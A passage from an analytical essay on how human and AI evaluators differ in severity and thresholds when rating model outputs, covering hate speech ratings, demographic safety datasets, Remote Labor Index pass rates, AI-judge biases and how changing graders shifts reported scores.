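Lower noise in the AI models' ratings could explain part of the pattern. The Rasch model assumes that all raters discriminate equally. If AI models are less noisy than people, their answers will change more sharply as comments become more hateful. On a scale fixed by human ratings, this would make their ratings look too low on the most extreme questions and too high on the mildest ones, but it would not change the order of the questions. Lower noise therefore can't explain why the hate speech question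 moved to an easier position and the dehumanisation question to a harder one when Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the AI models' ratings alone.

The two scales still ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.916. The differences between questions may not matter much if the goal is only to sort comments from least to most hateful, but they matter more for deciding which comments to remove.

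In the models' ratings, the thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack were in ascending order, while those for insult and inferior status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanisation, genocide and violence had no overall order. Human ratings of genocide had a similar problem, and the corpus's creators had already reduced that question to two categories after finding that people's thresholds were miscalibrated. A comment usually either calls for mass killing or doesn't, so the middle options are of little use.

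### Question order and targets

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the questions, putting genocide first and sentiment last. Most models then flagged less readily, although the change was significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving to a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84, a shift of 0.61 in severity. Its severity in the original order was −0.76, so the shift was almost as large as its original distance from 0.

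Asking one question at a time also changed some results. MiniMax M2.5 went from −0.40 to −1.03, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at −0.49. The models' order of severity stayed mostly the same (a rank correlation of 0.85). A threshold estimated when helpfulness is one of ten questions may therefore not apply to the same judge when helpfulness is the only question.

Severity also varied with whom the comment was about. After adjusting for the models' overall severity, all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than human raters did, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models tended to flag comments about Black people less readily than human raters did, and the less capable models more readily.

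Whether AI evaluators are stricter or more lenient than people depends on the material. In *StereoTales*, evaluators from Google's Gemini and Gemma families rated stereotyped associations as less harmful than people did for nearly every attribute, by as much as a point. In the hate speech study, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged comments more readily than the median person. A correction estimated on one kind of harm could therefore make ratings of another kind worse.

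### Human groups rating AI outputs

Studies of human groups differ most in whether the groups rated the same outputs. DICES (2023) and PRISM (2024) are both datasets on the safety of chatbot conversations. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that the larger DICES set has about 52 raters for each of 990 conversations, with a balance of raters from the United States and India. In PRISM, about 1,300 people from many countries rated only their own conversations. Differences in the conversations can't explain a gap between Indian and American raters in DICES, but they could explain one in PRISM, because people in different countries may raise different topics.

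Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight safety datasets, including these two. They sorted raters into cultural zones based on an international survey of values, and found that the zone helped predict safety ratings beyond age, gender and ethnicity in six of the datasets. But adding cultural zones reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average, and demographic variables reduced it by about as much. Most differences in severity were therefore between people in the same group.

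In a more detailed comparison, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions, for example to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated five qualities of each response on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each person received five responses at random from a common pool of 1,761, so each response had about three evaluators.

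The table shows odds ratios for expressing more agreement that a response had each quality. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| | Helpful | Sensitive | Emotionally aware | Toxic | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 51–60, against 18–30 | 0.59* | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Conservatives, against liberals | 1.00 | 1.28* | 1.27* | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Black people, against White people | 1.11 | 1.58* | 1.44* | 1.02 | 1.00 |
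| Men, against women | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.82* | 0.79* |
| Germans, against Americans | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of agreeing that a response was toxic were 18% lower than women's, though Ali and colleagues describe it as men rating responses "18% less toxic". If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of the youngest group found a response helpful, about 37% of those aged 51 to 60 would.

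Random assignment from one pool makes it unlikely that the groups received responses of different quality. The comparison between countries is harder to interpret, because Germans read machine translations that a native speaker had checked. Any difference in that row could come from the people, the translated responses or the translated questions.

Asking five questions also helps rule out some explanations. A group that tends to agree with any statement would have ratios above 1 in every column. A group that is lenient towards AI would have high ratios for the three good qualities and low ones for toxicity and stereotyping. No row clearly fits either pattern, though the row for men comes closest to leniency. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for sensitivity and emotional awareness but about the same for helpfulness and toxicity.

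With the helpfulness question alone, people in their fifties would look like severe raters overall, but their ratios for the other good qualities were close to 1. The difference between helpfulness and sensitivity is more than two standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent. This age group may have wanted something else from a helpful answer, or needed more helpfulness before agreeing. The 46 people over 60 had a ratio of only 0.91, so this may not be a general effect of ageing.

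Ali and colleagues merged the answers into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" before this analysis. This hides whether one group avoided the ends of the scale, and it leaves too few categories for Bond and Lang's test of threshold spacing.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected many more ratings per output. They recruited 637 people in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. Each image received 20 to 30 or more ratings. Each group rated 936 images on average, so the groups rated nearly the same material. Raters answered two five-category questions about each image, one on how harmful they found it and one on how harmful others would find it.

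The table gives the probability that a rater from one group gave a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–27 higher than 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but the age differences are negligible. If impressions are normally distributed, 0.57 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 0.53 to about a tenth. The images probably drew more disagreement than ordinary outputs would, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that trained safety raters had disagreed about.

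The gap is less than half as large for harm to others as for harm to the raters themselves, which suggests that part of the difference concerns how the images affect the raters. If the gap arose only because Black raters needed less harm before choosing a high category, it should be about the same for both questions. This isn't conclusive, because the question about others calls for a prediction, and raters might answer it using the standards they think other people have.

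A single question such as "How harmful is this image?" leaves raters to decide who might be harmed. If one population thinks of itself and another thinks of the general public, their ratings will differ even if they agree about how harmful the image is to each group.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

Asking people to compare two outputs cancels out general severity, because a participant who is equally severe towards both models will still prefer the same one. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models, then chose the better one or declared a tie on five dimensions, including task performance, trust and safety, and an overall winner.

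The rankings of the 28 models nevertheless varied by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of this variation will be noise, especially among models of similar quality, but noise will also affect the figures for politics and ethnicity.

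A general difference in severity therefore can't explain the age effect, but differences between the conversations might. Participants chose their own topics, and each conversation had only one evaluator. Magistral may be worse at answering the questions older people ask, in which case its outputs really were less helpful to them. Or older people may have different preferences about the same answers. Petrova and colleagues would need people of different ages to judge the same conversations to distinguish between these explanations.

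Comparisons also have a threshold, which is how large a difference people require before they declare a winner. Ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the choice of overall winner. Most everyday conversations probably give people little basis for judging safety.

### Different thresholds or different ideas of harm

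Two groups may rate harmfulness differently because one needs less harm to give a high rating, or because they disagree about what is harmful. Suppose two groups rate four types of output. The invented figures show how harmful each type appears, based on each group's ratings, if an analyst assumes that both groups have the same thresholds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, with lower thresholds | Group 2, with a different idea of harm |
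|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In both versions, group 2's average score is 0.5 higher than group 1's. If group 2 has lower thresholds, its scores are 0.5 higher for every type of output, and both groups rank the types in the same order. Subtracting 0.5 from all of group 2's scores would correct this difference. If group 2 has a different idea of harm, the whole gap comes from stereotypes, and the two groups' scores have a correlation of −0.2. The same subtraction would then make group 2's scores too low for the other three types and still leave a gap of 1.5 for stereotypes.

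Counting how many outputs each group flags can't distinguish these cases on its own. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that Black, Latinx and South Asian panels would each flag 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else would pass. That could reflect a different understanding of bias, or only slightly lower thresholds if many of the bias images were borderline.

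Comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them is more informative. Rastogi and colleagues divide a group's internal agreement by its agreement with raters outside it. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, and close to 1 for many other groups. A shift in thresholds would only slightly reduce agreement with outside raters. With the study's low overall agreement of 0.24, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise a ratio based on squared differences from 1 to about 1.03.

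However, a group can also have a high ratio because its members rate more consistently. If raters' impressions correlate at 0.36 within one group and 0.25 within another, and both groups have the same idea of harm, the correlation between groups should be 0.30. The first group's ratio is then 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. The earlier test of whether two populations respond to the same quality avoids this problem because it accounts for both groups' internal agreement.

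Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, reanalysed the image ratings without assuming that all raters perceive harm on a common scale. They object that item response models treat a group's different view of harm as poor fit or random error. Instead, they measured whether images with higher scores were more likely to be unsafe according to an outside reference, and whether unsafe images received higher scores than safe ones. One reference was trained raters who followed written guidelines, and the other was the rest of the crowd.

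When the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters did worst on both measures. When the trained raters were the reference, groups of Black raters did not, and Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure. Both measures depend partly on how a group uses the scale, so one low score could result from the group's thresholds. But those thresholds are the same whichever reference is used, so the change in which groups did worst is easier to explain if Black raters and the rest of the crowd disagreed about which images were harmful. The change also shows that a low score need not mean poor judgment, because the guidelines may have covered harms that the rest of the crowd missed.

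A simpler test would show both groups the same pairs of outputs and ask which output in each pair is more harmful. If the groups differ only in their thresholds, they should make the same choices apart from noise. If they have different ideas of harm, their choices should differ systematically for particular types of output, such as stereotypes.

Changing the instructions could also help. Describing what deserves a 2, 3 or 4 should reduce differences in thresholds, while defining harm more precisely should reduce disagreement about its meaning. Ali and colleagues defined each quality for all their participants, and the groups still differed. But in defining toxicity, for example, they listed rudeness, threats and attacks on particular groups without specifying how much of these should count as "agree" rather than "neutral". So the remaining differences could come from thresholds.

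Mishra and colleagues point out that analyzing ratings cannot explain why groups differ, and they recommend doing qualitative research as well. Raters' explanations are one source of qualitative evidence. The image dataset includes 5,372 written comments, which could show whether someone who rated an image 2 noticed the same things in it as someone who rated it 4.

These methods work because groups with different ideas of harm usually differ more in their ratings of some outputs than of others. If one group finds every output more harmful by the same amount, the methods fail, as tests of vignettes do, and asking raters to choose between pairs of outputs doesn't help either. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as a measure of how much distress the outputs cause in each group.

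## What differs between developers

Even when the same evaluators rate every developer's outputs, they may apply different thresholds to different developers. The Remote Labor Index is a useful example because it applies one procedure to every developer and gives each output a single verdict.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, product animations and browser games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the same deliverable. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

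In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives pass rates of 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Out of 240 projects, that would be 99 and 50 passes.

### A gap that a threshold could produce

Suppose evaluators' impressions of each developer's work follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is m and the threshold for a pass is t, the share that passes is Φ(m − t). The reported rates require m − t to be −0.22 for Fable 5.2 and −0.81 for Astra, a difference of 0.59. With Astra's mean at 0 and its threshold at 0.81, each row below gives exactly the reported rates:

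| Explanation | Mean quality of Fable 5.2's work | Threshold for Fable 5.2's work |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Some of each | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Lower threshold | 0 | 0.22 |

There is no evidence that evaluators apply a lower threshold to Fable 5.2. But if they did, the two percentages could not reveal it. (If quality had some other distribution, the size of the required shift would change, but the ambiguity would remain.)

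Bond and Lang's test of threshold spacing needs at least four categories, so it cannot be used on a pass-or-fail verdict, which has two. The evaluators choose between three verdicts, "worse", "as good" and "better", but the index merges the last two. Even if all three were published, the scale would have one category too few for the test.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, gives no confidence intervals for automation rates on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. If the two sets of 240 verdicts are independent, the standard error of the 0.59 gap is about 0.12, so the true gap probably lies between 0.35 and 0.83.

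### What the judging procedure can rule out

Evaluators see the AI's deliverable next to the professional's, and the majority of three votes decides the result. The professional's work is the same for every developer, so it serves as an anchor. An evaluator who is easily impressed will also be impressed by the professional's work, so the comparison largely cancels out this generosity. It does not cancel out differences in tolerance, meaning how far an AI's work can fall short before an evaluator calls it worse. Evaluators may differ in this, and they could be more tolerant of one developer than of another.

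Using the same projects for every developer ensures that none scores higher because it got easier work, but an evaluation can stop before a model has attempted them all. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, American export controls interrupted the evaluation of an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5, after 218 of the 240 projects. Its rate was then 16.1%. Depending on the 22 missing projects, the full rate could have been from 14.6% to 23.8%. Scale Labs now lists 15.8%.

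Hiding the developer's identity would rule out bias from reputation, but Mazeika and colleagues do not describe doing this. In separate comparisons between two AI deliverables, they randomised the order, which keeps a preference for the first one from favouring one developer. Evaluators could still respond to a recognisable style even if blinding were complete.

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the original pass-or-fail verdicts, but almost every deliverable failed then. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. If they each passed a random 41%, they would agree only 52% of the time, so high agreement on current models would be much better evidence of reliability. Publishing the three votes separately would also let analysts check whether evaluators are less consistent about one developer's work.

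Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, and two of them also rechecked a random sample of 50 projects for work that evaluators had wrongly failed, but found none. If a difference in thresholds explained the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra, evaluators would have misjudged the equivalent of 49 projects. A similar recheck of the current verdicts would probably find errors on that scale, unless the people rechecking shared the evaluators' bias.

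The 2025 recheck is less reassuring about current models because many of the early failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Few deliverables were then close to the threshold, so its exact position made little difference. Lowering the threshold by 0.59 would have raised a rate of 2.5% to 8.5%, while the same change now would double Astra's rate. Anthropic's page does not name the evaluators behind its figures, so it is an assumption that they followed the usual procedure.

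Correct verdicts about deliverables do not guarantee a fair comparison of the underlying models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, each company's own agent software, and allowed $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the others. Such choices can affect the results. In the original study, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects with one type of agent software and 0.8% with another. If better software or a larger budget leads to better work, the difference between the deliverables is impact, not DIF. A client would be right to prefer the better work, but someone comparing the models could wrongly attribute the difference to the models alone.

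### An AI judge that was too lenient on newer models

Human evaluation of these projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. Its developers set a single cut-off so that the judge's pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate. They then applied the judge to two newer models. The last column converts each difference in pass rates into a shift in the threshold, again assuming a bell curve:

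| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 0.50 |

The judge was therefore more lenient than people towards the newer models, by about the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra. This shows that calibrating a judge on one batch of outputs may not make it accurate on the next, but it does not show that human evaluators have a similar bias. The leniency differed by only 0.12 between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's, too little to distinguish from chance with this many projects.

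In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which AI agents still do unreliably. A judge that looks only at the pictures will favour any developer whose models produce polished images of poor work. The automated judge nevertheless ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it may be useful for tracking relative progress.

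### Features that evaluators reward

Length is a simpler feature that can sway judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded responses with a fixed piece of generic, harmless text and measured how much this influenced AI judges' choices between pairs of responses. Better judges showed less verbosity bias, but still some. The measure was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and about 0.13 for the larger models from the developer MiniMax.

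Suppose developer A's responses are typically 200 words longer than B's but no better. One judge adds 0.3 units of perceived quality per hundred words and another adds 0.2, so the first overrates A relative to B by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. If both judges rate the same outputs, an analyst will see that their estimates of the gap between A and B differ by 0.2, which is an interaction between judge and developer. The 0.4 they share will look like a real difference in quality, because ratings alone are not enough to detect a bias that every judge shares.

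A padding experiment can reveal it, because padding adds length without adding quality. Any resulting preference for the padded responses must be bias, even if every judge has it. Ba and colleagues have a model that separates the two parts. The log-odds that judge j prefers the first of two answers to question i under condition c are

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference for that answer, a_j is the judge's discrimination, and b_j is the judge's general tendency to choose it. δ_c is the condition's effect on the whole panel, and κ_jc is judge j's departure from that effect. Ba and colleagues changed the order of the answers and the judging instructions, but the condition could also be 200 words of padding. In the example, the average effect δ_c would be 0.5, and the departures κ_jc would be 0.1 and −0.1.

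Researchers could use the same design to test formatting by showing judges identical content as plain paragraphs and as a bulleted list. They would need to interpret the result more carefully than one for generic padding, because a list may make some answers easier to use and padding does not.

Small bonuses for style matter more when ratings are close together. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 AI judges to rate 5,000 pairs of responses, one response at a time. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. The results for Llama 70B were:

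| | Preferred response rated higher | Tie | Preferred response rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Ten-point scale | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale produced fewer ties, but also more reversals. A tie can hide a real difference in quality, and if two responses are near the same threshold, a slight preference for length or formatting can separate them. The ratings were also noisy. Over ten runs, even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating less than 80% of the time.

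Refusals can also produce an interaction. Zheng and colleagues found that people and reward models disagree about flat refusals, so they may rank the two developers differently if A's model flatly refuses malicious requests and B's offers general information instead.

The rule for scoring refusals, by contrast, affects every evaluator who follows it. When a safety filter flagged a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the model returned no answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers could count this as a failure or have the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded such a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks. Suppose a model solves 70% of the unflagged tasks and its replacement solves half of the flagged ones. The score is 64.4% if refusals count as failures and 68.4% with the fallback. Adding evaluators who use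 the same rule would not reveal this difference.

AI judges may also favour outputs from their own model family, which Ba and colleagues list as a known bias. To measure this preference, researchers need judges from at least two families to rate outputs from each family. In the earlier example, one population put A ahead by 0.5 and the other put B ahead by 0.1. If each population were a judge from a different one of the two families, those ratings would fit a true lead of 0.2 for A and a preference of 0.3 by each judge for its own family. Averaging the two judges' ratings gives A's true lead only if their preferences are equally strong. If all the judges come from A's family, they share the preference, so there is no interaction to detect.

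*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* includes an interaction of this kind, with human raters in place of a second family of judges. The AI judge's generosity to GPT submissions differed from its generosity to Claude submissions by 0.18 points, an inconclusive result.

### Developers that grade their own outputs

When each developer grades its own outputs, the evaluators differ, and the requests and the definition of success usually do too. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anthropic bases its harmlessness tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own usage policy and also tests for user wellbeing, bias and integrity.

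These measures define success differently, and OpenAI's own measures also differ from one another. A refusal rate counts only refusals as successes. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra instead reports improvements both in safely completing unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. A response that explains an attack in general terms, without usable details, might count as a safe completion but not as a refusal. If a tenth of a model's responses were like this, its success rate could differ by ten percentage points between the two definitions. OpenAI's evaluations hub uses a third measure, the share of outputs that an automated grader does not classify as unsafe.

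Developers can also differ in whether the rated output comes from the model alone or from the whole service. OpenAI combines refusals by the model with separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse, and it attributes the 91.5% to improvements in the model itself. Anthropic sends many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a user who chooses Fable 5.2 may receive an answer from Opus. A test of the whole service would rate the Opus answer, while a test of the model alone would rate Fable 5.2's own answer.

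The choice of requests can also favor one model over another. People who look for successful attacks on a particular model will collect requests that it handles badly. Another model might do better on those requests only because nobody searched for its weaknesses.

Suppose another developer reported that its model refused 95% of the requests in its own test. On the bell-curve scale, this is 0.27 higher than Astra's 91.5%. The other model may be safer by that amount, the requests in its test may be easier, or the grader may be more likely to count a response as a refusal. The two tests share no outputs or evaluators, so their scores have no common zero point. The 1.14-unit difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret, provided that OpenAI used the same requests and grader for both.

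Two developers' scores can't be linked just because their benchmarks share a name. Anthropic's table of results includes a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, on which Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. The gap would disappear if GPT-6 Cyber's tasks were 0.44 standard deviations harder. The Remote Labor Index results in the same table come from a shared set of projects, so different task difficulty can't explain any gap between those scores.

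Two developers could link their tests by running both models on both sets of requests and passing every response through both graders. Each model would then have four success rates, one for each combination of requests and grader. Comparing the models within a combination removes the effects of the requests' difficulty and the grader's general severity. If one model leads in all four, the ranking doesn't depend on whose test is used. If each model leads under its own developer's grader, the graders rank the models differently, and the developers could have people read the responses that the graders scored differently.

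### Replacing the grader

A developer's figures can also change from one report to the next without any change in the outputs. In September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results to correct a misconfigured evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations. Upgrading an automated grader can also change the figures, even when nobody has made a mistake.

Yang and colleagues studied such upgrades by giving the same material to different AI judges. In the first three datasets below, judges chose between two responses. In the last, they gave one of three labels to a single response. The figures show how often each judge matched the reference answer:

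| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A judge with almost 20 times as many parameters did much better on LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs. It did worse on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict, but those declines are small enough to be chance. No judge was the most accurate on every dataset. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets, and none of those differences was statistically significant. A newer grader is therefore not necessarily better, and a grader that works well on one developer's test may work less well on another's.

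These accuracy figures don't show whether a new grader would raise or lower a developer's safety rate. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe. The old grader catches 60% of them and the new one catches 90%, and neither flags any safe responses. The reported share of safe responses would fall from 94% to 91%, even though the model hadn't changed.

Running the same grader several times does little to solve the problem, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues used a majority vote of five runs of Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar instead of a single run, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

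The software around a grader can also favour one developer. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two responses swapped places. Suppose an evaluation always shows developer A's response first, and the judge picks the first response whenever its verdict depends on order. If the other verdicts split evenly, A would win 57% of comparisons against an equally good competitor. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software also treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first response. Randomising the order prevents both problems from systematically helping one developer.

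A developer that keeps its old outputs can measure the effect of a new grader by using it to regrade them. Suppose the old model scored 94% with the old grader and the new model scores 93% with the new one. If the new grader gives the old model's saved responses 91%, the new model has improved by two points, even though the published score fell by one.
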